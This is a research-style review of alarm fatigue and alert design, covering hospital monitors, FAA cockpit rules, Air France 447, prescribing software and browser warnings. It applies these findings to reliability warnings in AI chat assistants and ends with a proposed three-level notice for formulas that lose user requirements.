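Boston Medical Center counted more than 12,500 audible alarms a day from the 28 monitored patients on one cardiology unit, according to America's Essential Hospitals' *Sorting Sounds* (2014). The hospital then asked clinicians which alarms mattered, silenced those that didn't, and required staff to respond to all the rest. Audible alarms fell by 89%, and the share of nursing staff who found the noise acceptable rose from zero to 64%.

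The hospital then made similar changes on all its medical and surgical units, where alarms fell from 1 million a week to 400,000, as Fox News reported in *Boston hospital works to eliminate alarm fatigue*. This 60% reduction was large, but well short of the first unit's.

*A team-based approach to reducing cardiac monitor alarms* (Dandoy, Davies and Flesch, 2014) describes a cut from 180 to 40 alarms per patient per day on a 24-bed bone marrow transplant unit at Cincinnati Children's Hospital. The hospital's announcement, *Project Reduces "Alarm Fatigue" in Hospitals by 80 Percent* (2014), lists four changes: staff set each child's initial alarm limits by age, replaced the electrodes daily, reviewed each patient's limits daily, and stopped monitoring children who no longer needed it. Because staff made these changes together, nobody can tell how much each one contributed.

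Short delays can also prevent a lot of alarms, because many problems correct themselves. One study that Jacques and Williams cite lowered the blood oxygen limit to 88% and had the monitor wait 15 seconds before alerting staff, and alarms fell by more than 80%. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) suggests that delays could help elsewhere, since 87% of the 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less.

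A designer might use data like Drew and colleagues' to choose the length of a delay. One unit in San Francisco had 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart trace that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood. By the usual criterion, the change has to last at least a minute, but 91% of these alarms ended sooner. A one-minute delay would have silenced those and kept every alarm that met the criterion. A chat warning could also wait for more evidence, such as a second faulty reply, but by then the bookkeeper may already have used the formula.

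Adjusting alarms one patient at a time reduces alarms for those patients but may not make the whole unit quieter. *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (2018) describes a randomised trial on eight wards at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. On four of them, researchers gave staff a daily list of up to four patients with the most alarms, and staff discussed what to change at their regular safety meeting. The most common decision was to take the child off the monitor.

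Patients whom the staff discussed had 135 fewer alarms over the next 24 hours. But similar patients whom nobody discussed also had 38 fewer, probably because patients tend to have a quieter day after an unusually bad one. The discussions accounted for about 97 of the 135. This is a reason to be careful with before-and-after figures from hospitals without a comparison group, especially if they chose a unit that was already noisy.

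The alarm rate for whole wards didn't change, because staff discussed fewer than one patient per ward per day and new patients with many alarms kept arriving. The researchers recommend first adjusting default alarm settings and delays, which affect every patient, and then holding meetings only about the few patients who still have many alarms.

### Did patients do better?

The evidence that these changes reduced alarms is much stronger than the evidence that they helped patients. Boston had no incident reports involving cardiac alarms after its project, but America's Essential Hospitals gives no number for the period before it. Cincinnati's announcement includes no patient outcomes, only the expectation that staff would respond faster to important alarms. In the Philadelphia trial, no patient had a cardiac or respiratory arrest after a discussion, and none of the 26 calls to the emergency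 team were related to the changes.

Hospitals can probably remove a large share of their alarms without obvious harm. Showing that this saves lives is harder, because deaths from missed alarms are rare and a single unit may go years without one. For the same reason, an AI company that halves its warnings shouldn't assume that users now catch more faults without measuring what they catch.

### Alerts in prescribing software

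When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn that it interacts with another one or that the patient is allergic to it. Like a chat warning, the alert is text that interrupts someone trying to finish a task, and one click dismisses it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

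Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the alerts about drug interactions and allergies, but the median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests.

Among clinicians, the chance of accepting any one reminder was 30% lower for each extra reminder they got per visit. Suppose a clinician gets 32 reminders in ten visits, which is typical for the study, and accepts 20% of them, or about 6.4. A colleague who gets 42 would accept 14%, or about 5.9, which is slightly fewer in total. This is a comparison between clinicians, not an experiment, so some other difference between them may explain part of the result.

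Repetition had a separate effect. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance fell by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it.

If people simply got used to an alert, acceptance should fall in the months after its introduction. Ancker and colleagues found this decline for only one of six new reminders, the one for flu vaccination, probably because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to settle the matter, and an earlier study they cite found that responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

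A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are ignoring good advice. An interaction alert at each renewal is a nuisance if the patient has taken the two drugs together for years without trouble. Ancker and colleagues couldn't check which overrides were appropriate. Timing also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

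If the bookkeeper closes a notice about disputed invoices at turn 9, showing it again at turns 10 and 11 would probably achieve little and might make her less likely to heed the next warning. It would make more sense to repeat the notice only when the situation changes, for instance when she asks the assistant to draft the payment reminders.

### Nurses and chat users

Hospital alarms differ most from AI reliability warnings in volume. A nurse hears alarms from several patients and machines, and sometimes from other nurses' patients, while a chat user typically sees one assistant. Even a badly designed reliability warning is unlikely to appear 187 times a day. We therefore can't use the delays that Bonafide and colleagues measured after 80 unnecessary alarms in two hours to predict how a user will respond after three unnecessary warnings.

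Nurses have more reason than chat users to tolerate alarms. They are trained in what the alarms mean, are accountable for the patient, and can't leave. A chat user who finds warnings annoying can turn them off or switch to another assistant, perhaps after only a few false alarms. Hospitals also restrict who may disable an alarm, but it would be hard to justify stopping an adult from hiding warnings while working on a spreadsheet.

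AI warnings are also harder to check than hospital alarms. A nurse can often see at a glance that a patient is sitting up and talking. A user can't spot a faulty formula that way, so they may mistake a correct warning for a false alarm.

Adding alerts can also create new work. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review, covers 48 studies that looked at alerts. The effects were mainly negative in 30 of them and positive in 14. Some nursing staff had turned the alarms off or avoided them because of earlier experience with alarm fatigue.

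Unlike most hospitals, AI companies can count every warning from the first day. Boston could measure its alarms quickly because all its equipment with alarms came from one supplier. A company that runs an assistant could test a warning silently by logging when it would have appeared. A few sessions might cause most of the warnings, just as one patient produced 45% of the alarms that Drew and colleagues checked. The company could then fix the rule for those sessions before users saw the warning.

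## What do cockpit alerting standards require?

Cockpit alerting standards require every alert to tell the pilots what is wrong and how soon they need to act, and discourage alerts about anything the pilots don't need to know. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets these standards for airliners and other large aircraft. The FAA's main rule, *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, took effect in January 2011 and replaced a rule from 1977, when cockpits used separate coloured lights.

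The FAA explained the rule in two documents with the same title. The notice that adopted the rule, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), includes the agency's replies to manufacturers and pilots. An advisory circular, also titled *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), describes one acceptable way to comply. Neither document covers AI assistants, so applying them to a chat window takes some interpretation.

### What an alert must tell the crew

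An alert must give the crew the information they need to identify the problem and decide what action to take, if any. The draft rule required alerts to let the crew "determine corrective action". Boeing and a pilots' union objected that this could mean that the display gives instructions, that the alert works out the right action, or that the pilots do. The FAA replied that the pilots decide, but it refused to say only that an alert should "help" them, because the system has to supply enough information for an informed decision.

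The FAA recommends that text messages identify the general system, the specific component and the nature of the problem. A failure in the left hydraulic system might appear as "HYD L FAIL". The bookkeeper's equivalent would be "Euro formula, turn 9: no longer excludes disputed invoices".

The crew must also be able to tell which part of the aircraft an alert refers to. The FAA's example is a fire warning for one engine that pilots could mistake for a warning about another. If the bookkeeper has two formulas in the same session, a notice under the latest reply could easily lead her to check the wrong one.

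The FAA advises against starting spoken alerts with "don't", because a pilot who misses that word would hear the opposite instruction. Users who skim a notice can make the same mistake, so "Check the formula before sending reminders" is safer than "Don't send the reminders yet".

The system must remove an alert when the condition that triggered it ends. Airbus asked for some flexibility when the data needed to determine this are missing. The FAA left the rule unchanged, but added that if an alert stays on because those data are missing, pilots should usually assume the problem is still there. Similarly, a notice about the dispute condition should disappear when the assistant restores that condition, but not just because the user has changed the subject or compaction has removed the turn.

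Pilots may be able to clear a message from the screen to make room for others while the fault continues. They should then be able to recall it and have some way of knowing that it exists. In a chat, closing a notice could leave a small mark beside the faulty formula.

### Three levels of urgency

The rule ranks alerts by how soon the crew must know about a problem and how soon they must respond. The first two examples in the table are real alerts and the third is hypothetical.

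| Level | Awareness | Response | Colour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate | Immediate | Red | The aircraft is about to hit the ground, and a voice calls "Pull up" |
| Caution | Immediate | Later | Amber or yellow | The aircraft may be approaching windshear, a sudden change in the wind |
| Advisory | Needed, but not immediately | Possibly later | Any except red or green | A spare pump has failed, which may affect the landing |

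These levels are based only on time, whereas those in the hospital standard are also based on the severity of the harm. Neither set is based on how likely the alert is to be right.

The FAA notes that warnings about nearby terrain must come before other warnings, and that a manufacturer may need to raise the urgency level of some alerts in certain phases of flight. An assistant could likewise raise the level of an unresolved notice about the dispute condition once the bookkeeper asks it to send the reminders.

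Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses. For example, a stall warning might combine a light with a stick shaker, which vibrates the pilot's controls. Cessna argued that some cautions needed to use only one sense, but the FAA kept the requirement because the crew must be immediately aware of cautions too. An advisory is normally only visual and appears where the crew regularly checks.

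Most chat notices should probably work like advisories in this respect, since a sound would be out of proportion to a doubtful formula. A sound might be justified if an assistant is working unattended and needs an answer before it sends the reminders.

The rule also limits other uses of red, amber and yellow, because pilots who see these colours everywhere may stop treating them as urgent. Weather radar can use red for dangerous storms, but the FAA considers these colours generally inappropriate for marketing and other uses unrelated to safety. An AI company that uses amber for reliability warnings should therefore choose another colour for upgrade offers.

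Airbus wanted to use red flags on the main displays for failures that need an immediate response only in some situations. The FAA refused because pilots would lose time working out which kind of flag they were seeing. The final rule does allow amber for both cautions and advisories, which was already Boeing's practice. Boeing and Airbus said that no known accident or incident had resulted from confusing the two.

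### Silencing an alert without making it a habit

Pilots can usually silence a warning or caution by pressing a lit switch. The system must allow this each time the alert occurs, unless the alert has to be continuous.

A stricter requirement covers alerts that go off because the alerting system itself has failed. If a broken sensor sets off a fire bell that won't stop, the noise could prevent the crew from flying safely, so they need a way to silence it. But they must not be able to do this by accident or "by habitual reflexive action", and once the alert is off, the cockpit must show that clearly. The FAA doesn't accept pulling a circuit breaker as the main method. The aim is to stop the bell or flashing light without hiding the rest of the alert.

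A chat application could apply the same principle by letting users close one notice with a click but turn off all reliability warnings only in the settings. The chat would then show that warnings are off. Otherwise, a user who turned them off months earlier might take the absence of warnings as a sign that the assistant is reliable.

This wouldn't stop people from dismissing individual notices without reading them, as doctors often do with alerts in prescribing software. The cockpit rule also allows quick dismissal of routine alerts. To keep pilots from dismissing alerts out of habit, the FAA relies mainly on preventing unnecessary ones.

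### When should the cockpit stay quiet?

The FAA recommends a single alerting philosophy for the whole cockpit, a set of principles for deciding when to give an alert, how urgent it is, how to present it and how to combine it with others. Without one, the designers of the engines and the hydraulics might each treat their own alerts as the most important.

Assistants could have the same problem if separate teams add notices about compaction, usage limits and accuracy. An outside checker, such as the browser extension that Elangovan and colleagues built, would add signals with their own colours and thresholds. The FAA advises manufacturers who add equipment to an existing aircraft to integrate the new alerts into the aircraft's alerting system where possible.

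Conditions that the crew doesn't need to know about should not cause an alert. For example, the crew may not need to know that a sensor has failed if others can do its job, but they do need to know if it was the only one. By this reasoning, compaction needs no warning if the summary still contains all the user's requirements. The application could still record it somewhere less prominent, as aircraft do with maintenance messages.

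The FAA distinguishes two kinds of unwanted alert:

- A false alert results from a failure in the alerting system or its sensors. For example, a broken heat sensor might cause a fire warning for a cold engine.
- A nuisance alert comes from a system that is working as designed, but is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances. For example, an alert about an unusual flap setting is a nuisance if the crew has deliberately chosen that setting for landing.

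An engineer can fix the false alert by replacing the sensor, and the nuisance alert by changing the rule that triggers it. The distinction is less useful for AI detectors, because they make mistakes even when nothing is broken. When a probe wrongly flags a genuine name, it is usually working as designed. The FAA's terms would make that a nuisance alert, although most users would call it a false alarm. To fix it, the designer has to improve the detector or change its threshold.

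#### Inhibition

Manufacturers can also program the system to hold back an alert during part of a flight, which the FAA calls inhibition. The FAA recommends inhibition when the alert could dangerously distract the crew or prompt a dangerous response, and gives takeoff and landing as examples of phases to test. For instance, a message about a minor fault just before the aircraft leaves the runway might make the pilots brake when continuing would be safer. The manufacturer should show that delaying the alert doesn't reduce safety.

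For an assistant, this would mean not interrupting users mid-task unless they need to act now. If the bookkeeper is typing a question about column headers, a notice about disputed invoices can wait until she has finished, but it must appear immediately if she is about to copy the formula into her workbook.

This rule is harder to apply in a chat than in a cockpit. An aircraft's systems can recognise takeoff from measurements such as speed and height, but an assistant has little evidence of what the user is doing in other programs. A designer should therefore delay notices only briefly, and never hold them until after an action such as sending the reminders.

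Pilots can inhibit some alerts themselves. In the flap example, they could tell the system in advance that the unusual setting is intentional, and the cockpit would show that they had inhibited the alert. If a chat application lets the novelist mark her plot changes as intended, it should also show that it is inhibiting those alerts.

#### Grouping

One failure can set off many alerts. When an engine shuts down, the generator, hydraulic pump and air supply it drives stop working too. For such cases, the FAA describes an "umbrella message" that tells the crew about the engine shutdown and replaces the separate messages about its effects.

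Compaction could cause a similar cascade. If the summary leaves out the dispute condition and the next five formulas lack it, the user needs one notice that reports the lost condition and lists the affected formulas. Five separate notices would take longer to read and might omit the cause.

A "collector message" groups alerts that have no common cause. For example, "DOORS" can replace separate messages about several open doors. The FAA recommends collector messages when several faults together require a different response than each would alone, as when an aircraft loses two hydraulic systems. In a chat, a user might only need to reread one reply after a single contradiction, but several unrelated faults might be a reason to consolidate the requirements and start a new session.

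### The stall warning on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The account of the stall warning in the 2012 final report from the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, shows how an alert can mislead people when it depends on the same measurements as the failing system.

Ice crystals blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The speed displayed on the left side fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a continuous stall warning began, with a voice repeating "Stall, stall".

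An aircraft stalls, or loses lift, when the angle at which its wings meet the air (the angle of attack) is too steep. Lowering the nose corrects this, but the pilot continued to raise it. After 54 seconds the stall warning stopped, although the angle of attack was above 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

The warning stopped because of a rule meant to prevent false alarms. The sensors that measure the angle of attack need enough airflow to work, so the system treats their readings as invalid and turns off the stall warning if all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. The stall itself, rather than the ice, had brought the airspeed readings below 60 knots, since the three displayed speeds had recovered from the icing more than half a minute earlier.

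When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice, he reacted by raising the nose, which silenced it. The warning therefore seemed to encourage raising the nose when he should have lowered it. It sounded eight more times in the 75 seconds after it first cut out, according to FlightGlobal.

The system could detect a stall, detect no stall, or be unable to determine whether there was one. The crew heard a warning in the first case and silence in the other two, so they couldn't tell the last two apart by sound. Three sets of sensors didn't help, because the stall affected all of them at once. In its guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to look for this kind of problem, in which a single failure disables both a system and its alert.

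An assistant's requirement checker could fail in the same way if compaction removes the list of requirements it uses. The checker should then show that it can't check the reply. Any warning already showing should stay until a valid check clears it. Some warnings will stay on too long as a result, so the designer has to accept more false alarms in return for fewer cases where the absence of a warning misleads the user.

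The warning's silence probably didn't cause the crash. The captain returned to the cockpit just as the warning was stopping, and the BEA thought it was doubtless already too late to recover by then. The crew had also failed to respond to the warning during the 54 seconds when it was sounding. An Airbus source told FlightGlobal that "the situation was not ambiguous and the stall was obvious".

The BEA's explanation gives more weight to alert design and training. A different alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and the crew may not have noticed the new sound. The stall warning had also sounded briefly just after the autopilot disconnected, which may have made it seem unreliable. Crews in earlier incidents had tended to dismiss similar warnings as false.

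The crew had no clear visual sign of the stall either. The marker that normally shows the stall speed had disappeared, and the red warning light could have meant many other emergencies. The aircraft gave both visual and audible warnings, but only the sound identified the problem. An icon that flashes in a chat window without naming the fault would have the same weakness.

No message identified the original problem either. Several systems had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the screen showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the automatic throttle. The crew may have thought they were facing many separate failures, and they never began the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The BEA recommended that Europe's aviation regulator study a dedicated warning for this situation. It also recommended reviewing how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds.

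In May 2026, a Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter (DW, *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash*, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal.

### What doesn't carry over from the cockpit

Cockpit alerts can be short because pilots learn what they mean. The FAA expects pilots to get the right response from checklists, training or basic flying skills, and some aircraft display the correct checklist along with the alert. "HYD L FAIL" is enough for a pilot who knows the procedure for a hydraulic failure. A chat user has no such training or checklist, so the notice must explain in plain words what to do.

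The two copilots on Air France 447 had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning and knew what to do. The BEA concluded that such exercises don't prepare pilots for the surprise of a real emergency. If trained pilots can fail to recognise an alert they have practised for, designers shouldn't expect ordinary users to work out what an unfamiliar symbol means.

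Airliners also have at least two pilots, so one can fly while the other reads the messages. The bookkeeper has to do her work and judge the warning by herself.

The biggest difference between cockpit alerts and AI assistant warnings is certification. Before an airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer has to analyse how its systems could fail, what happens if an alert fails, and what happens if a system and its alert fail together. This is possible because an aircraft has a fixed set of parts and a limited range of uses. A general-purpose assistant may handle spreadsheets, medical questions and fiction on the same day, and its faults can change when the company updates the model.

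Aviation's lists of possible failures aren't complete either. Flying quotes the BEA as saying that the A330's stall warning turned off at an angle "never" met in flight tests "or even considered". Certification also didn't prevent the Boeing 737 MAX from entering service with a sensor-disagreement alert that didn't work on many aircraft.

AI companies can still borrow some of the FAA's testing methods. The agency recommends that pilots with varied backgrounds evaluate alerts separately and in combination, under realistic conditions. A company could do the same with users of varied experience, and include cases where the detector has failed. It would also have to keep looking for missed faults after release, since no list made in advance could cover everything people ask an assistant to do.

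## How many levels should a warning have, and what should each say?

A reliability warning should have few levels, perhaps only one, and each should tell the user what is wrong, what could happen and what to do. In laboratory experiments, graded warnings saved people unnecessary work, but in one comparison a single level with a stricter threshold did even better. Evidence from web browsers suggests that a warning's layout affects behaviour more than its wording. Designers should first check whether the application can fix the fault itself, because even a good warning is weak protection.

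### Repair before warning

Safety engineers rank the ways of controlling a hazard, and warnings come near the bottom. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the American institute for workplace safety research, lists five types of control in order of general effectiveness. *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025), from OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, puts warnings in the fourth type, administrative controls. The last column of the table applies the same order to the bookkeeper's formula.

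| Control | In a workshop | In the bookkeeper's session |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic solvent | Train the model until it no longer drops earlier requirements |
| Substitution | Use a less toxic solvent | Let ordinary software swap column D for column G, so the model doesn't rewrite the formula |
| Engineering controls | Fit a guard to the machine | Check each new formula against a list of her requirements and repair it |
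| Administrative controls | Train workers and put up warnings | Show a notice about the missing condition |
| Personal protective equipment | Wear gloves | She tests the formula on a few rows herself |

The University of Notre Dame's *Hierarchy of Controls* adds that it is common to combine controls and that greater risks call for more effective ones. A notice might be enough while the bookkeeper is trying out formulas, but an interlock would be better once she asks the assistant to send the reminders. An interlock stops a workshop machine from starting while its guard is open. Here, the application would hold the reminders until the formula behind them had passed a check.

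For smaller risks, the application can often fix the problem without notifying the user. If a check finds that a formula lacks a requirement, the application restates the requirement to the model, checks the new formula, and shows only the result. A false alarm then wastes some computing and a second or two of waiting, but doesn't distract the user. The threshold for attempting a repair can therefore be much lower than the threshold for a warning.

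Restating requirements helped only slightly in Ma and colleagues' programming tests, and it can also introduce mistakes. If the bookkeeper has since decided to chase disputed invoices, and the application restores the old condition to leave them out, she gets a formula she didn't ask for. A small grey line under the reply, such as "Kept from turn 3: leaves out disputed invoices", would let her spot this without interrupting her.

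Repairs also make the remaining warnings less precise. The earlier detector had 32% precision when 50 of 1,000 turns were degraded. If silent repair fixes 30 of those 50 turns, the detector flags 18 of the remaining 20, along with 98 healthy turns, and its precision falls to 16%. A designer who adds a repair step should therefore also raise the warning threshold.

### Alarms that show how likely a fault is

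Warning levels in hospitals and cockpits rank urgency, whereas a likelihood alarm shows how likely it is that something is wrong. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms in 1988, though their experiment had only four participants and found a benefit only when the participants were busy.

An ordinary alarm has one threshold and two states, on and off. A likelihood alarm usually keeps that threshold and adds a stricter one. The system shows a tentative alert, perhaps in yellow, if the evidence passes only the first threshold, and a red alert if it passes both. The total number of alerts stays the same, but the user knows which ones are more likely to be right.

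*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) compared alarms with two, three and four states, counting the green all-clear as a state. In a simulated chemical plant, 44 students did subtraction problems to order supplies while an automatic system checked 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. At each alert, a student had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container and could not check it first. The alerts were worded "potentially too high" (yellow), "probably too high" (amber) and "too high" (red). The students had practised with the system and knew how often each colour was right.

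| System | Alerts | Share correct | Alerts acted on, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 68 red | 43% | 38 |
| Three states | 16 red | 88% | 16 |
| | 52 yellow | 29% | 12 |
| Four states | 16 red | 88% | 16 |
| | 18 amber | 50% | 12 |
| | 34 yellow | 18% | 1 |

Students with the graded systems made fewer wrong decisions, and those with four states made the fewest. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. Since the students could only guess which alerts of a given colour were right, the figures in the table imply about 22 unnecessary repairs with two states, 10 with three and 9 with four. The number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly. The results were similar in an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, which Wiczorek and colleagues summarise. People acted on about 70% of ordinary alarms, but with a three-state system they acted on 99% of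 red alerts and 31% of yellow ones.

In another version of that earlier experiment, people could check a container before deciding, which is closer to the bookkeeper's position. Graded alerts no longer reduced wrong decisions there, because people with either system checked most of the doubtful cases. But graded alerts still left more time for the other task, since people often acted on red alerts without checking.

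### When do extra levels help?

The students with four warning states ignored almost every yellow alert, as if it were green. They may have treated the system as a two-state alarm, with a single threshold between yellow and amber. If so, an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold could have provided the same benefit.

The same laboratory later tested this with 59 students, and the stricter two-state alarm did best. It was right 69% of the time, and people acted on its alarms so consistently that they missed fewer faults than users of any other system, even though the alarm itself missed more. The researchers still saw a case for four states, because few companies would want to take responsibility for an alarm they had deliberately set to miss more faults.

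Warnings seem to gain little from having more than four states. In *The more the better*, Balaud and Manzey (2015) tested three, four and five states on 48 people. Participants made more correct decisions with four or five states than with three, but the results for four and five did not differ significantly. Student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* got no benefit from a third level, although their alert graded the distance to other aircraft, which isn't quite the same as the likelihood of a fault.

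Extra warning levels may do harm when a system is usually right. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), students searched images of baggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items. One version of the system marked each image "Danger" or "Safe". The other added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for when the system was less confident. The two versions did about equally well when the system was right 70% or 80% of the time. At 90%, the graded version did worse, and students using it told dangerous bags from safe ones less well than the system did alone. Only six students took part at each level of accuracy, so this is a hint at most. In interviews, students with the 70% system wanted more information from it, while those with the 90% system were happy to follow its advice.

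Nearly a third of the containers and bags in these experiments had something wrong with them, but degraded assistant turns are probably rarer. Suppose a stricter threshold picks out 30 of the detector's 140 warnings per 1,000 turns, and 25 of those 30 are correct. Of the other 110, only 20 are correct, a precision of 18%, which is the same as for the yellow alerts that students ignored. Showing users warnings they will learn to skip makes little sense, so the application can use the weak evidence to trigger a silent repair and show users only the strong cases.

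### What browser warnings have shown

The students in these experiments knew they would face alarms and earned money for handling them well. Browser warnings interrupt people who just want to reach a page, so they provide the best field evidence on how the public treats warnings in software. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt recorded 25.4 million of these warnings in Chrome and Firefox, mostly in May and June 2013. The table shows how often users clicked through to the site.

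| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may be an impostor) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the connection may not be secure) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings, so people don't generally ignore warnings. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, but SSL warnings are often false because a badly configured website can trigger one without any attack.

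Users ignored Chrome's SSL warning much more often than Firefox's, and repetition may be part of the reason. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome warned again at every visit. Someone who leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times has ignored one warning out of two in Firefox and nine out of ten in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites when their connection looked unsafe, so cautious decisions about those sites weren't counted. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

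Akhawe and Felt also found signs of warning fatigue. The most common SSL error in Chrome made up 56% of SSL warnings, and users clicked through it 81.8% of the time. They clicked through warnings about expired security certificates, a rarer error, 57.4% of the time and took longer to decide. The two errors also differ in other ways, so frequency may not fully explain the difference. Akhawe and Felt advise designers to work out in advance how many warnings a new system will produce.

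Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened the technical details. The bookkeeper probably won't click "Learn more" to find out which condition is missing.

#### Changing the design and the text

*Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, describes how Google then tried to improve Chrome's SSL warning. The new version had simpler text and a layout that favoured the safe choice. A bright blue button led away from the site, and users had to click "Advanced" to see the link for continuing. In the summer of 2014, the researchers randomly assigned users of Chrome's test versions to one of four warnings.

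| Text | Layout | Users who stayed away from the site |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone made almost no difference, but the new layout raised the figure by 26 points. After Google released the grey version to everyone, users heeded 62% of warnings, up from 37%. The rate was still 61% several months later, so novelty can't explain much of the improvement.

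Understanding improved far less. In a separate survey, people read the text of a warning and were asked whether ignoring it might let malware onto their computer or let a hacker read their email. After reading the new text, 49.2% correctly chose the second answer, compared with 37.7% for the old text. Guessing would score 50%. When the survey asked what a hacker might see if the warning appeared on a bank's website, 65% of those who read the new text chose "All of the above", which wrongly included documents on their own computer. Only 18% chose the correct answer, bank statements.

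Felt and colleagues count this as a partial success, because leaving a suspicious site is nearly always safe, even for someone who doesn't know why they should. That argument is weaker for assistants, because a user who abandons a good session over a false warning loses time and perhaps useful context. A bright button therefore suits a quick step like comparing two formulas. For a restart, the user should see the reasons and find it just as easy to carry on.

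#### Seeing the same warning again

People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, an effect called habituation. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) used brain scans and found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply on only the second exposure. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues) followed people over a five-day working week and found that attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline.

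One remedy is a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance between showings. Vance and colleagues tested one that added a symbol, turned its background red, jiggled or zoomed in. In a three-week field experiment with permission warnings for phone apps, people heeded ordinary warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller for the changing ones. According to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), the changes led people to heed warnings 20% more of the time.

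These tricks have drawbacks for an assistant. If red means a more serious fault, a designer can't also use it for variety, and making a notice jiggle doesn't make it more likely to be correct. It would be better to vary the content by opening each notice with the particular fault. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw the same message repeatedly in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its content changed. If every notice opens with "This reply may contain errors", the bookkeeper could easily miss the one about disputed invoices.

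### Wording

Wording matters more in a chat notice than in a browser warning, although new text alone didn't change what Chrome users did. A browser can stop the page from loading, and the right response is almost always to leave. The bookkeeper has to find a fault in a formula, so she needs to know what to look for.

The text should name the fault, its consequence and what the user should do. Specific instructions work better than general ones. Felt and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to follow "open a window" than "use in a well-ventilated room". They also replaced Chrome's explanation of untrusted certificates with a short sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit card details.

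They found it hard to be brief, simple and specific at once, because network attacks are complicated. This is easier in a notice about a dropped requirement, because the user wrote the requirement and already understands it. For example, "This total now includes disputed invoices" is specific and takes six words. If the detector has only a vague score, such as a jump in token entropy, there is no fault to name, so the application should run a further check before it shows anything.

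Signal words such as "Danger" and "Warning" should match the severity of the possible harm. The American standards body ANSI pairs them with colours, from red for the greatest risk to orange and then yellow. Felt and colleagues left these words out of SSL warnings because the standard ties them to physical injury, a risk that a browser can't assess. By the same reasoning, a spreadsheet notice needs no signal word, though "Warning" might be right for a mistake in a drug dose. The strength of the claim should also match the evidence, so a notice should say "may include disputed invoices" when the case is doubtful and "includes disputed invoices" when a program has compared the two formulas.

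Designers should avoid words that describe a human state, such as "tired" or "confused". There seems to be no experiment on how users respond to such words in a warning, but they suggest the wrong remedy. Rest helps a tired person, so a user might take a break and return to the same session, with the faulty replies still in the context window. A warning such as "The assistant is getting tired and may make mistakes" also doesn't tell the user what to check.

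### A three-level example

The following design is an untested illustration, and its numbers of turns are guesses that a company would have to replace with its own data. It assumes the application keeps a list of the user's requirements outside the session, checks each formula against the list, and tries one silent repair when a check fails. The levels differ in how much of the session seems affected, and so in what the user should do.

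| | Level 1: check this | Level 2: restate the requirements | Level 3: start afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A formula lacks a requirement, and the silent repair fails | This happens again within ten turns | It happens again within five turns after the user has confirmed the list |
| Display | A grey line directly under the formula | An amber box above the typing area, which stays usable | The same amber box, with the list of requirements open |
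| Text | "This total now includes disputed invoices. Clients could get reminders for bills they are contesting. Check the formula before using it." | "Two recent formulas left out your requirements. Other totals may be wrong too. Confirm the list before you go on." | "Formulas are still leaving out requirements you confirmed. The next one may too. Start a new session with your list." |
| Action offered | "Compare" shows the last correct formula beside the new one | "Review list" lets the user edit the requirements, which the application then sends to the model | "New session" carries over a summary: the confirmed list and the last correct formula |
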